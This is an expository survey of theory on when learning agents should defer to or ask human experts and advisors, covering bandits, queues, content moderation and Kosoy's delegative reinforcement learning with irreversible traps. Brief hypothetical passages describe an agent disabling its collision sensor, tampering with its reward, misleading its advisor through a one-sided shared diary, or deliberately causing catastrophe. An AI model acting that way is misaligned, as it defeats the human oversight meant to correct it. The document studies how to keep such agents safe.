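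After a handover, the algorithm learns from the expert's choice even if it never sees the outcome, as when a doctor takes over a patient's treatment. Su and colleagues assume that the expert picks actions with higher expected rewards more often, so frequent choices indicate high rewards. Specifically, the expert picks action a with probability proportional to exp(α f(a)), where f(a) is the action's expected reward and α measures the expert's reliability. When α = 0, the expert chooses at random, and when α is large, the expert almost always picks the best action.

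If rewards are a linear function of d features, the number of handovers is at most of order d² log T/Δ². This bound grows only logarithmically with T for a fixed Δ, but halving Δ quadruples it. If the expert loses ℓ per case on average relative to the best action, the handovers add at most ℓ times their number to the regret. The remaining rounds add a term that grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

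Su and colleagues also derive a bound from the safety guarantee alone. Ignoring logarithms, the total loss is at most about

ℓd²/Δ² + ΔT

The regret bound is smallest when Δ is proportional to (ℓd²/T)^(1/3), which gives a regret of order (ℓd²T²)^(1/3). Δ then shrinks as T grows, so the bound on handovers rises as T^(2/3) instead of staying nearly constant. For any fixed ℓ above zero, the regret bound grows faster than √T. It is no larger than the bound for a standard algorithm without an expert only if ℓ is at most about d/√T. With ten features, that limit is 0.1 for 10,000 cases and 0.01 for a million, so this choice of Δ suits an expert who is almost always right.

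The paper's formula for ℓ gives too low a value for some experts. With K actions and a maximum reward of R, the formula is R(K − 1)/(exp(αR) + K − 1), which is about 0.02 for four actions, R = 1 and α = 5. This value is correct if the three wrong actions are worth 0. If they are worth 0.7 each, the same expert chooses one of them 40% of the time and loses 0.12 on average. The regret bounds still hold if ℓ is set to the expert's largest average loss in any case that can arise.

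In a simulation with a very unreliable expert (α = 1), the version of MixUCB that saw only the expert's choices stopped asking the expert after about 100 of 300 rounds. It collected less reward than the algorithm without an expert, because the expert's mistakes outweighed the benefit of safer exploration.

### When the available experts change

A hospital's specialists work in shifts, so an agent may not be able to call the one it prefers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) lets the set of available experts change in every round. The learner sees a case and a list of available experts, then either chooses one of n labels itself or picks an expert. It finds out only whether that choice was right and what it cost.

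The learner gives every label and every expert a score, which is a linear function of the case's features, and usually picks the available option with the highest score. With a small probability γ it picks at random instead, since it would otherwise learn nothing about low-scoring options. Over T cases, the random choices add up to γT to the regret. A smaller γ makes the score estimates noisier, and the regret from this noise grows roughly as √(T/γ). The two amounts are equal when γ is about T^(−1/3), which gives a regret bound of order T^(2/3).

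Dang and colleagues prove that rate and improve it to √T under a further condition on how concentrated the scores are. Both results assume that linear scores are well suited to the problem. The main term grows as N^(3/2), where N is the number of labels plus the number of experts. With four labels, going from two experts to twelve makes this term more than four times as large.

The benchmark is the best single set of scores in hindsight, applied to whoever is available. If an expert's accuracy changes in a way the features don't capture, as when a doctor tires, the benchmark doesn't account for the change either, so low regret against it is little evidence that the learner handles fatigue well.

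### When each deferral lengthens a queue

The models so far assume that an available expert answers immediately. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, a system either accepts a language model's answer or defers the question to human experts, and each deferral makes later questions wait. The state consists of the backlog b and the model's confidence level j. The system's choices affect the backlog but not the model's confidence on the next question, so the problem is again an MDP.

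The paper counts costs instead of rewards, so V and Q are now expected costs and lower is better. A wrong answer costs e, a review costs c, and each waiting case costs h per round. The model is right with probability q_j at level j, and the experts are always right. If the experts finish n cases in this round, then

Q_t(accept) = hb + e(1 − q_j) + E[ V_{t+1}((b − n)⁺) ]

Q_t(defer) = hb + c + E[ V_{t+1}((b + 1 − n)⁺) ]

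where (·)⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero and V_{t+1} is the lowest expected future cost for a given backlog, averaged over the next question's confidence level. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

Q_t(defer) − Q_t(accept) = c + G_t(b) − e(1 − q_j)

where G_t(b) = E[ V_{t+1}((b + 1 − n)⁺) − V_{t+1}((b − n)⁺) ] is the congestion cost of one more case in the queue. The system should defer when this difference is negative, so when e(1 − q_j) is greater than c + G_t(b). In terms of the model's accuracy, it should defer when

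q_j < 1 − (c + G_t(b))/e

Suppose a wrong answer adds 1 to the loss, a review adds 0.2, and each waiting case adds 0.05 per round. The experts finish one case per round with probability 1/2, and they still have to clear the queue after the last question. One remaining case waits two rounds on average, which adds 0.1. Two cases add 0.3 in total, because the second has to wait for the first, and three add 0.6. If the system defers the last question when the queue is empty, the experts finish it at once half the time and otherwise it adds 0.1 on average, so G is 0.05. The same calculation for longer queues gives the following thresholds for the last question.

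| Cases already waiting | Congestion cost G | Defer if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

A system that considered only the review cost of 0.2 would defer whenever its answer was less than 80% likely to be right, whatever the backlog. A system that also considers the queue sends an answer that is 60% likely to be right to an expert when one case is waiting, but not when two are. The paper proves that the congestion cost never falls as the backlog grows. It also proves that the best policy never uses a higher threshold than the one for an empty queue at the last question, which is 0.75 here. Earlier in the day, an extra case may also get in the way of later questions that need an expert more.

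### Learning the threshold

The system knows the costs but has to learn the accuracies q_j. Adding up Q* − V* over all rounds cancels the intermediate V* terms, as it did for rewards, and leaves the regret:

R(T) = E[ Σ_{t=1}^{T} ( Q*_t(s_t, choice_t) − V*_t(s_t) ) ]

Each term is zero if the choice was optimal. Otherwise it equals e times the distance between the model's accuracy and the threshold. If the model is 90% accurate and the threshold is 0.75, a needless deferral adds 0.15e. This amount already includes the extra waiting that the deferral causes later, so that waiting isn't counted separately. When the accuracy equals the threshold, either choice is optimal.

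The algorithm, KL-PBD, works as follows.

1. For each confidence level, it counts the completed reviews and the share in which the model was right.
2. From these it calculates a lower bound on the accuracy, which is zero if there are no reviews yet.
3. It solves the whole planning problem as if the lower bounds were the true accuracies.
4. It defers if the lower bound for the current question is below the resulting threshold.

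The lower bound is the smallest accuracy q that satisfies n · KL(p, q) ≤ log T + log log T, where n is the number of reviews, p is the share of reviews in which the model was right, KL is the relative entropy, and T is the number of questions. Suppose T is 100,000 and the system accepts the model's answers only once the bound reaches 0.75. If the model was right in 90 of 100 reviews, the bound is about 0.68, so the system keeps deferring. If it was right in 900 of 1,000, the bound is about 0.84, so the system accepts its answers.

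The queue complicates this because a system that underestimates the model also predicts that it will need the experts more often later, which raises its estimate of the congestion cost. It may then accept an answer it should have deferred. The proof bounds the effect of the underestimates on V and shows that this effect shrinks as reviews arrive. The queue also delays feedback, but the number of missing reviews cannot exceed the queue's capacity.

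A queue of fixed capacity does not change the rates given earlier, because the delays add only terms that are constant or logarithmic in T. For M confidence levels, the regret bound is still M log T with a fixed gap and √(MT), up to logarithmic factors, in the worst case. The M log T bound is also inversely proportional to the smallest nonzero distance between an accuracy and a threshold.

The paper tests KL-PBD with Qwen language models on three sets of questions, using the answer keys in place of human experts. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of matching answers served as its confidence. On medical exam questions, the larger model was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. A policy that treated this confidence as the true probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best variant of KL-PBD on those questions. The same policy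 was competitive over 100,000 questions on two sets of mathematics problems, where agreement was a better predictor of correct answers.

### A benchmark without delays

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a platform that must decide at once whether to keep or remove a post. It can then send the post to a reviewer, who may reverse the decision. Lykouris and Weng cite Facebook's figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer. A wrong decision does damage in every period until a reviewer corrects it or people stop viewing the post.

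Without a review, the platform makes whichever decision has the lower expected loss. Suppose posts of one type do harm of 1 with probability 0.4 and are worth 1 otherwise. The expected loss is 0.4 from keeping such a post and 0.6 from removing it, so the platform keeps it, and a review would save 0.4 per period. Posts of another type are equally likely to do harm of 0.1 or be worth 0.1, so a review would save only 0.05. Reviewers' time is therefore better spent on the first type, even though the second seems more borderline because its average harm is zero. Lykouris and Weng admit a post for review when a weighted version of the loss that a review would avoid over the post's lifetime exceeds the number of posts of that type already waiting. This count stands in for the delay that admitting the post would cause others, so the platform does not need to forecast arrivals or reviewers' hours.

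Their benchmark knows how harmful each type of post tends to be and gets an immediate review for each post it admits, subject to the reviewers' total capacity over a window of time, which no real queue can match. With M types and a longest lifetime of L periods, the average regret per period is at most of order √(ML), and any deterministic policy incurs at least order √L in the worst case. This regret comes from waiting, so it does not shrink as T grows. Having to learn how harmful each type is adds a term of order ML/√T, which does shrink. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* instead uses a benchmark that faces the same queue as the learner, so its regret comes only from having to learn, and the average goes to zero.

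The platform also has more to learn than KL-PBD does, because it must learn which decision to make without a review. Optimism about the benefit of reviewing the current post is not enough, because when the queue is long, even an optimistic estimate may not justify a review, and the platform can go on making the wrong decision for an entire type of post. Lykouris and Weng therefore admit some posts to the queue purely for their labels. These posts go to the front, but only one may wait there at a time.

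Both models assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers err 10% of the time, the expected loss from deferring rises by 0.1e, which lowers the threshold for an empty queue in the table from 0.75 to 0.65. Reviewer errors also distort learning. On yes-or-no questions where the model is right 95% of the time and the reviewer's errors are independent of the model's, the two agree in only 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86% of cases. A system that treats the reviewer's answers as the truth will underestimate the model's accuracy, however many reviews it collects, and defer too often.

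### Paying for an answer without having to follow it

An expert who is often wrong can still be useful if the errors follow a pattern. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026), the learner makes its own numerical forecast and may pay an expert for another. Before seeing the expert's answer, it chooses a correction function, which may depend on how far the answer turns out to be from its own forecast. It then uses the corrected answer. The learner sees the true outcome in every round, but sees an expert's answer only if it has paid for it.

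Suppose the learner's temperature forecasts have a mean squared error of 3. An expert's forecasts are 2 degrees too high on average, and their errors have a variance of 0.25, so their mean squared error is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. With a fee of 0.5, using them unchanged gives a total loss of 4.75 per round, so the learner should never ask. If the learner subtracts 2 degrees from each expert forecast, the total loss falls to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75.

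This changes the benchmark. For each round, the new one takes the smaller of the learner's own expected loss and

min over experts and corrections of { E[ (outcome − corrected answer)² ] + fee }

The benchmark policy is chosen using the probabilities, but it must also select the expert and the correction before seeing the answer. It may leave the answer unchanged, so it does at least as well as the best policy that must use answers as they are. In the example, a learner that never asks has zero regret against the old benchmark and a regret of 2.25 per round against the new one. A learner that asks and corrects perfectly has a regret of −2.25 per round against the old benchmark.

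The learner must learn the correction while deciding whether the expert is worth the fee. Its early losses reflect a poor correction, so a useful expert can seem not worth the fee, and if the learner stops asking, the correction never improves. Montreuil and colleagues show that the total loss from imperfect corrections grows at most logarithmically with the number of times the learner asks the expert. Their algorithm widens its confidence margins to allow for this loss and gives less weight to observations made when it was very uncertain. Its regret against the new benchmark is at most of order √T log T if the best corrections and the expected losses follow linear models in known features.

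The tests used one synthetic series and three temperature or weather series, with other models or simulated sensors as the experts. The method had a lower cost than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. On weather data from Jena, its cost was 3.73, compared with 4.02 for the best of the seven. Most of this advantage seems to come from correcting the answers. When simpler methods for choosing experts used the same corrections, the best of them matched the new method on three of the four series.

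The proof requires that asking does not affect the outcome. This is true of a weather forecast, but not of a driver taking the wheel, because the driver's "answer" is an action that has already moved the car, and the agent can no longer correct it.

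## Handing over dangerous decisions when mistakes are irreversible

In the models so far, a mistake could do only limited damage, because the car returned to its garage after every commute, or a badly judged case was followed by a new one. But a driver's actions move the car, and some movements can't be undone. Driving off a bridge ends the current journey and prevents every later one.

### Why the earlier bounds fail without resets

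A trap is a state from which lost long-run value can never be recovered. In Kosoy's minimal example, an agent starts in state s₁ and has two actions, a and b. As long as it chooses a, it stays in s₁ and earns 1 per step. If it ever chooses b, it moves to s₂ and earns 0 forever, whatever it does next. In a second environment, a and b swap roles. The agent doesn't know which of the two it is in.

Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of the two environments. Before its first action the agent has no evidence, so it chooses b with the same probability p in both. It loses everything with probability p in the first environment and 1 − p in the second. Over n steps, the two expected regrets therefore add up to about n, so at least one is about n/2 or more. Learning can't help, because the agent is already either safe or trapped by the time it has any evidence.

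The regret bound for UCRL2-MC relies on resets to limit the damage from irreversible mistakes. It multiplies each modelling error by H, the most reward that a mistake can lose before the next reset. Without resets, H would have to cover the whole remaining future, and the bound would exceed the total reward that could be lost.

Some papers drop the resets but still divide time into episodes, and in each episode they compare the agent with the best policy from the state the agent has reached. An agent stuck in s₂ earns 0, but so does the best policy from there, so by this measure its regret stops growing once it is trapped. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for low regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore.

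Other papers assume that there are no traps. This assumption is hard to defend for a spacecraft, an operation or a rescue, unless the designers have a simulation accurate enough to train in. Without one, the agent needs to know something about the dangers in advance. People often have this knowledge but can't write it down formally, so it may be easier to let the agent ask them.

### A sane advisor

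Delegative reinforcement learning follows Clouse's "ask for help" protocol, in which a human advisor takes the action whenever the agent delegates. Kosoy knew of no earlier regret bound for this protocol in environments with traps.

The decisions go on for ever, so the value is a discounted sum, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

V = (1 − γ) · E[ r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + … ]

Every reward is between 0 and 1. The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that matter. With γ = 0.999, the horizon is 1,000 steps, and a normalised regret of 0.1 corresponds to a total loss of about 100. Regret is sublinear if normalised regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

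An action is safe if it does not reduce the value that remains achievable in the limit as γ approaches 1. A ten-step detour loses at most about 10(1 − γ), which vanishes in the limit, so the detour is safe. An action that permanently lowers the reward from 1 to 0.99 per step is unsafe, because it loses 0.01 at any horizon. Small permanent losses therefore count as traps, along with fatal accidents.

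The advisor follows a policy μ, which Kosoy calls ε-sane if it meets two conditions in every state:

- the advisor takes only safe actions;
- the advisor takes some optimal action with probability above ε.

"Optimal" here means best for every γ close enough to 1. The first condition is very strong, because it requires the probability of an unsafe action to be exactly zero. The second is weak, since with ε = 0.01 the advisor may choose badly almost 99% of the time.

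The benchmark is the value of the best policy for the true environment. This value is the same whether or not the agent can delegate, because an agent that knew the environment would gain nothing by delegating.

An agent that always delegates avoids every trap but can still have linear regret. Suppose two actions are safe, one earning 1 and the other 0, and the advisor chooses between them by tossing a coin. This advisor is ε-sane for any ε below 1/2, yet an agent that always delegates has a normalised regret of 0.5 at every horizon. To do better, the agent has to learn from the advisor which actions are safe, and from the rewards which safe action is best.

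### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent starts with N hypotheses, each specifying the transition probabilities of the environment and how the advisor would behave in it. One hypothesis must be true, and the advisor must be ε-sane under all of them. The agent knows the reward for each state and initially gives every hypothesis a probability of 1/N. It then proceeds as follows, where T now stands for the length of an interval instead of the total number of steps.

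1. At the start of each interval of T steps, the agent draws one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities.
2. At each step, it looks up the best action under this hypothesis.
3. It checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the agent takes the action. If not, it delegates.
4. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the advisor's action.
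5. It drops every hypothesis whose probability is below a threshold η and rescales the others.

If the agent drops the hypothesis it has drawn, then until the interval ends it takes any action that passes the check, and delegates when no action passes.

The check in the third step is a calculation and does not involve asking the advisor. It works because a sane advisor never takes an unsafe action, so any action the advisor has any chance of taking under a hypothesis must be safe if that hypothesis is true.

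In the example with actions a and b, the advisor would always choose a in the first environment and b in the second. Whichever hypothesis the agent draws, its preferred action fails the check, so it delegates. The advisor's choice then reveals which environment the agent is in, and the agent never has to ask again. This single delegation reduces the regret from half the attainable reward to zero.

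Learning takes longer if the advisor rarely takes the best action. Suppose a car can either cross a frozen lake each day, which earns 1, or follow the shore, which earns 0.5. Either the ice always holds, or it breaks at the first crossing and the car is lost. The advisor is a local driver who knows which is true. The driver crosses the lake 10% of the time if the ice holds, and never crosses if it would break. The agent initially assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5.

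When the agent draws the hypothesis that the ice holds, its best action is to cross, but the driver would never cross if the other hypothesis were true, so the agent delegates. If the driver crosses, the ice must be safe, and the car crosses every day from then on. If the driver follows the shore, the odds that the ice holds fall by a tenth. With η = 0.01, the agent drops this hypothesis after 44 such delegations and keeps to the shore for good. If the ice holds, there is about a 1% chance (0.9⁴⁴) that the driver follows the shore all 44 times, in which case the car loses 0.5 every day after that.

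The threshold can also lead the agent into danger. Suppose the car has a thermometer, and the readings leave only a 0.5% chance that the ice would break. The agent ignores this possibility and crosses without asking. Without the threshold, it would have to keep asking about any danger it could not completely rule out.

### Four sources of regret

Kosoy bounds the average regret over the N hypotheses, taking each in turn as the truth:

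average regret ≤ C · [ ηN + t̄/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²) · (1/ε + |A|) ]

Here |A| is the number of actions, t̄ measures the loss from a non-fatal mistake, and C is a constant that Kosoy leaves unspecified.

The term ηN accounts for the risk that the agent drops the true hypothesis. The proof starts with an imaginary agent that learns which hypothesis is true whenever it is about to drop that hypothesis. This agent never takes an unsafe action, because the true hypothesis is always among those it checks. The real agent behaves the same way until it drops the true hypothesis. A hypothesis with a probability below η is true less than a fraction η of the time, and the agent drops hypotheses on at most N − 1 occasions, so the chance of dropping the true one is at most η(N − 1). The agent may then lose everything, a normalised loss of 1.

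The term t̄/T covers mistakes the agent can recover from. At the end of an interval, the imaginary agent has lost no long-run value, but it may be in a less convenient state than the best policy would have reached. The loss depends on how quickly the value changes with γ. For example, a car ten steps from a place where it can earn a reward of 1 per step has value γ¹⁰, whose derivative is at most 10. Let t be the largest such derivative over all states, and t̄ its average over the hypotheses. The agent can lose about (1 − γ)t̄ per interval, and there are 1/((1 − γ)T) intervals within the horizon, so the total is t̄/T.

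The square root in the third term comes from following the wrong hypothesis. If the agent earns less than it would with the right one, the rewards are evidence about which hypothesis is true. By Pinsker's inequality, an average loss of x per step in an interval gives the agent at least 2ηx² of information. The agent can learn at most ln N in total, which is an average of ln N/M over M = 1/((1 − γ)T) intervals. The average loss is therefore at most √(ln N/(2ηM)), which matches the third term up to a constant.

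The last term comes from delegating. When the agent delegates because its preferred action fails the check, the advisor would take that action with probability above ε under the hypothesis the agent drew, and with probability zero under some other hypothesis. Both hypotheses have probability at least η. Observing the advisor therefore yields information of order ηε, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). Because the advisor may choose badly, the proof counts every interval that contains a delegation as a total loss of (1 − γ)T. Another factor of 1/η appears because the proof compares the agent with one that has drawn the true hypothesis, and the chance of drawing it may be as low as η. The number of actions appears because the proof requires ε to be below 1/|A|.

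Lowering η makes the agent less likely to discard the true hypothesis, but leads to more delegations. Longer intervals reduce the second term but keep the agent committed to a wrong hypothesis for longer. If η shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the interval length T grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4), all four terms shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the number of delegations grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). A horizon 10,000 times as long gives a tenth of the normalised regret and ten times as many delegations. The total loss before normalising grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, compared with the power 1/2 for UCRL2-MC.

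A reader of an early forum post on the method objected that an agent with any chance of entering a trap must have linear regret. This is true of an agent that keeps the same settings at every horizon. Here the designer chooses the horizon first, and a longer horizon means a lower η and a smaller chance of entering a trap. The drawback is that extending the horizon later requires changing the settings.

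### How large the constants are

An average over hypotheses is little comfort if the true one is where the agent does badly. The bound for any single hypothesis is N times as large. With the best choice of η and T it becomes

regret ≤ C · [ N⁶ ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t̄ + 1) ]^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

With ten hypotheses, ε = 0.1, two actions, t̄ = 1 and C = 1, the bracket is about 5.5 × 10⁷, and its fourth root is 86. A regret bound of 0.1 then requires a horizon of about 5.5 × 10¹¹ steps, or 1,750 years at ten decisions per second. For horizons below 55 million steps, the bound is above 1, which is the largest possible regret. With twenty hypotheses, the required horizon is 83 times as long.

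The limit on delegations is more encouraging. At a horizon of 5.5 × 10¹¹ steps, the formulas in the proof give η = 0.001 and T = 200. The agent has a just under 1% chance of dropping the true hypothesis. If it doesn't drop it, it delegates at most about 61,000 times on average over the hypotheses, or at most about once every nine million steps.

The regret bound does not depend on the number of states. The agent can use what it learns in one state to rule out a hypothesis, including that hypothesis's predictions about thousands of other states. This helps only if the list of hypotheses is short. A list covering every possible combination of dangers in 800 states would be astronomically long.

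Kosoy proves no lower bound, and some problems are far easier than the theorem suggests. On the frozen lake, the designer could set T = 1 and η = 1 − γ. For a horizon of a million days, the agent would then give up on the ice after about 130 delegations without a crossing. If the ice holds, the expected total loss is about 70, while the horizon term in the theorem's bound, a million to the power 3/4, is about 32,000. The lake is easy because a single crossing by the driver shows that the ice holds.

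### If the advisor takes a risk

The lake example also shows how much depends on the advisor never taking an unsafe action. Suppose the ice breaks in one crossing out of 100, and the driver, who should never cross, does so once and survives. Under every hypothesis the agent considers, a sane driver never crosses dangerous ice, so the agent concludes that the ice is safe. The driver's single crossing would probably have done no harm by itself, but the agent now crosses every day and, on average, loses the car after 100 days.

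Rare mistakes also add up over many delegations. If an advisor makes a fatal mistake once in 10,000 decisions, 61,000 delegations would lead to about six fatal mistakes on average, and the chance of avoiding them all would be around 0.2%. The theorem does not cover an advisor with this error rate, even though people would not call a surgeon or pilot with the same rate reckless.

### Weaker advisors and corrupted states

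An earlier forum post, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets stricter conditions on the advisor. Only the advisor sees the rewards, so the agent has to infer from the advisor's choices which actions are worth taking. The best action must therefore be the one the advisor is most likely to take, though an imperfect advisor who takes better actions more often can qualify. The driver who follows the shore 90% of the time when the ice is safe would not qualify, and the agent would learn to follow the shore too.

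*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) lets the agent see the rewards and introduces the ε-sane advisor. This condition on the advisor is weaker than the one in the earlier post, and the total loss grows as the horizon to the power 3/4 instead of 2/3. The 2019 paper has the same 3/4 rate. The 2017 post also covers countably infinite sets of hypotheses, for which the regret for each hypothesis still goes to zero, but at no guaranteed rate.

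Both posts allow for corrupted states, in which neither the reward signal nor the advisor is reliable. For example, a car's software might earn high rewards by disabling the sensor that reports collisions, or by misleading the driver who is supposed to correct it. Kosoy only requires the advisor to be sane in uncorrupted states, and never to take an action there that could lead to corruption. There must also always be an optimal action that avoids corruption. The proof then treats corruption as a trap by replacing all the corrupted states with a single inescapable state that has zero reward, and the regret bound keeps the same rate.

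In a comment on Kosoy's post, Michael Cohen suggested that the result might apply only to ergodic environments, where every state can be reached from every other and so there are no traps, because a step in the proof assumes that all states are reachable from the starting state. However, this assumption does not require a way back. In the example with a and b, the agent can reach s₂ from s₁ but can never return, so the environment meets the assumption and still has a trap. Cohen also questioned the post's claim that standard regret bounds apply only to episodes. The 2019 paper more carefully describes most known bounds as either episodic or limited to environments without traps.

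Kosoy concedes that the conditions are still unrealistic for human advisors. The conditions also rule out one of the main reasons for wanting a capable machine, to prevent catastrophes that people can't prevent themselves. If a disaster could happen at any moment, every delay risks a permanent loss, so a sane advisor would already have to be taking the best possible countermeasures.

### Catastrophes the advisor cannot prevent

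A later extension of the theory relaxes this condition by adding dangerous states, in which a catastrophe may strike at each step with a probability of order δ. The advisor may lose long-run value at a rate of order δ in these states, but must still avoid all permanent losses in safe states, after somebody has averted the catastrophe.

Let τ be the expected time that the best policy needs to reach safety. If τ is much shorter than the horizon, and δ is much larger than 1 − γ, the normalised regret is at most of order

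δ · τ^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(−3/4)

In one example, an agent can succeed where its advisor would fail. A device will go off unless someone enters the right code of n binary digits. Every keystroke sets it off with probability δ, and confirming a wrong code always sets it off. The advisor types and deletes digits at random, but recognises the right code when it appears and confirms it with probability ε. The advisor nearly always deletes a wrong code. The advisor would need on the order of 2ⁿ keystrokes alone.

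The agent has a list of hypotheses, each with a different code. It draws a hypothesis, types its code, and delegates the final confirmation to the advisor. If the advisor confirms, the danger is over. If the advisor keeps deleting the code, the agent moves on to another code. The advisor must be able to recognise the solution but doesn't need to be able to find it.

In the published example, δ is about 1/n⁵ and the horizon is about n⁶. For a code of n = 30 digits, δ is roughly one in 24 million. Someone who knew the code would set the device off about once in 800,000 attempts. The advisor alone would need around a billion keystrokes and would almost certainly set it off. The bound on the agent's regret is of order n^(−1/4), which tends to zero very slowly. Even if all the constants are 1, the bound is 0.43 for a 30-digit code and falls to 0.1 only at 10,000 digits.

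### Objections to the advisor and the hypotheses

Readers of the posts have also questioned whether a human could be a sane advisor to a machine that is better at planning. A person who acts sensibly alone may not do so when taking over halfway through somebody else's plan. If an agent has half built a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors can't be relied on to take a safe next step.

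One proposed answer is a shared diary that counts as part of the environment. The advisor writes down the reasoning behind any complicated plan before acting on it. Since the agent may take only actions that the advisor might take, it too must write an explanation that the advisor could have written before it acts on such a plan. No theorem covers the diary yet. The diary also leaves room for manipulation, because the agent could write down every argument the advisor might have thought of in favor of a plan and leave out all the arguments against it.

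The agent might also build a harmful device that looks harmless to the advisor. The theory rules this out only if the advisor never takes part in anything they do not understand, which would also rule out many useful plans. One critic asked whether the method adds any safety beyond having a human review every action. In its present form it adds little safety, and its main benefit is that the agent needs far fewer reviews.

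The same critic doubted that ignorance is the main danger, and worried more about a machine that works against people and deliberately causes a catastrophe. The theory does cover some of these cases. For example, an agent that tampers with its own reward signal can be described as not knowing which states are corrupted. An advisor who never tampers gives it that missing information, as long as the agent's hypotheses include one in which tampering leads to corruption.

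The critic also saw finding the right list as the main difficulty. The reply was that any highly capable machine needs a detailed model of the world, including people, so modelling the advisor should not be much harder. The critic was not persuaded, and expected many more hypotheses to lead to capable behaviour than to behaviour that is both capable and safe. The theorem does not settle this disagreement, because it assumes that the true hypothesis is on the list from the start. It also assumes a finite number of states, although Kosoy expects similar results to hold for a much larger class of environments.

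## Asking a mentor and reusing the answer in similar situations

Kosoy's agent needs a list of hypotheses that includes the true one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead assume that if a mentor has shown the agent a safe action in one situation, the same action is probably safe in a similar one. The agent can then act alone in situations similar to those it has already asked about, and ask in all others.

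### When the only goal is to avoid a catastrophe

The 2024 paper leaves reward aside. Let q_t(s, a) be the probability that action a in state s causes no catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened before. The probability of getting through all T steps is the product

q_1(s_1, a_1) × q_2(s_2, a_2) × … × q_T(s_T, a_T)

The agent tries to make this product nearly as large as it would be if the mentor had chosen the actions in the same states. The mentor follows a fixed policy μ, which gives one action μ(s) in each state s. When the agent asks, it sees μ(s) and takes that action. It never observes the probabilities q_t, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe happened, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. Asking carries no penalty, but the number of questions must grow more slowly than T.

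Sublinear regret would be too weak a goal here. Suppose the agent adds a risk of 1/√T at every step. This risk goes to zero as T grows, but when T is 10,000 it is 1% per step, and the chance of surviving all 10,000 steps is 0.99^10,000, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total added risk to go to zero. As with Kosoy's agent, the designer fixes the horizon first and then chooses settings to suit it.

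### Why a few questions are not enough

Similarity alone does not make this possible. To prove it, Plaut and colleagues draw states at random between 0 and 1, allow two actions, and divide the line into f equal sections. A coin toss decides which action is safe throughout each section. The other action is safe at the edges of the section and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability L/(2f). L limits how fast the risk can change with distance. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the agent can't use an answer from one section to work out which action is safe in the next.

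With L = 1, a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, the agent asks nothing in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, so it makes around 450,000 wrong choices with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each. Its chance of survival is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000, although the mentor would have survived for certain.

The proof requires the number of sections to be well above the number of questions and well below T. With only 1,000 sections, the agent could ask once in each. With a million, the risk in the middle of a section would be 1 in 2 million, and even an agent that was wrong at every step would survive at least 60% of the time. A suitable number exists whenever the number of questions grows more slowly than T, and the agent's chance of survival then tends to zero, even if it knows L and every future state in advance.

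### Limits on the mentor's policy

The construction works because the mentor's policy can follow any of 2^f patterns. Plaut and colleagues avoid this by giving the agent a class of policies Π that contains the mentor's policy μ and is not too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension, the largest number of states on which the class can produce every combination of two actions. For example, suppose each driver in a class brakes for every bend sharper than some threshold and keeps their speed on the rest. This class has VC dimension 1, because no threshold makes a driver brake for the gentler of two bends and keep their speed on the sharper one. The class of all patterns on the coin-toss sections has VC dimension f, which grows without limit.

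A finite VC dimension is enough if the states are somewhat random. Specifically, the environment must be σ-smooth, meaning that it never makes any set of states more than 1/σ times as likely as some fixed baseline distribution does. Without this condition, if the class consists of thresholds on a continuous scale, an adversary could keep choosing a state in the middle of the range where the true threshold might still lie, and the learner could be wrong every time. The states can be arbitrary if the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes such an adversary can force on the best possible learner. This excludes thresholds on a continuous scale, because their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

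Smoothness is a strong condition for deterministic systems. If the current state and action determine the next state, σ can be at most the baseline probability of that next state. With a million states that are equally likely under the baseline, 1/σ is at least a million, and the bounds below grow in proportion to 1/σ.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

The 2024 paper leaves open whether an agent can also earn a high reward in an MDP with irreversible actions and no resets while asking less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can, under the same kind of assumptions. Each step runs as it does with deferral, except that when the agent asks, the mentor only names an action, μ(s_t). The agent then takes an action a_t itself, which may differ from the mentor's.

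The agent doesn't observe rewards in this model either. Its regret is

Regret(T) = E[ Σ_{t=1}^{T} r(s^μ_t, μ(s^μ_t)) − Σ_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) ]

where s^μ_t is the state the mentor would have reached at step t after starting from the same place and acting alone. The benchmark is therefore V^μ, the value of the human alone. Mentor and agent each have their own run of T steps, so an agent that enters a trap the mentor would have avoided goes on accumulating regret until the end.

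What carries over between states is an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. For every two states s and s′,

‖ p(· | s, μ(s)) − p(· | s, μ(s′)) ‖ ≤ L · ‖ s − s′ ‖

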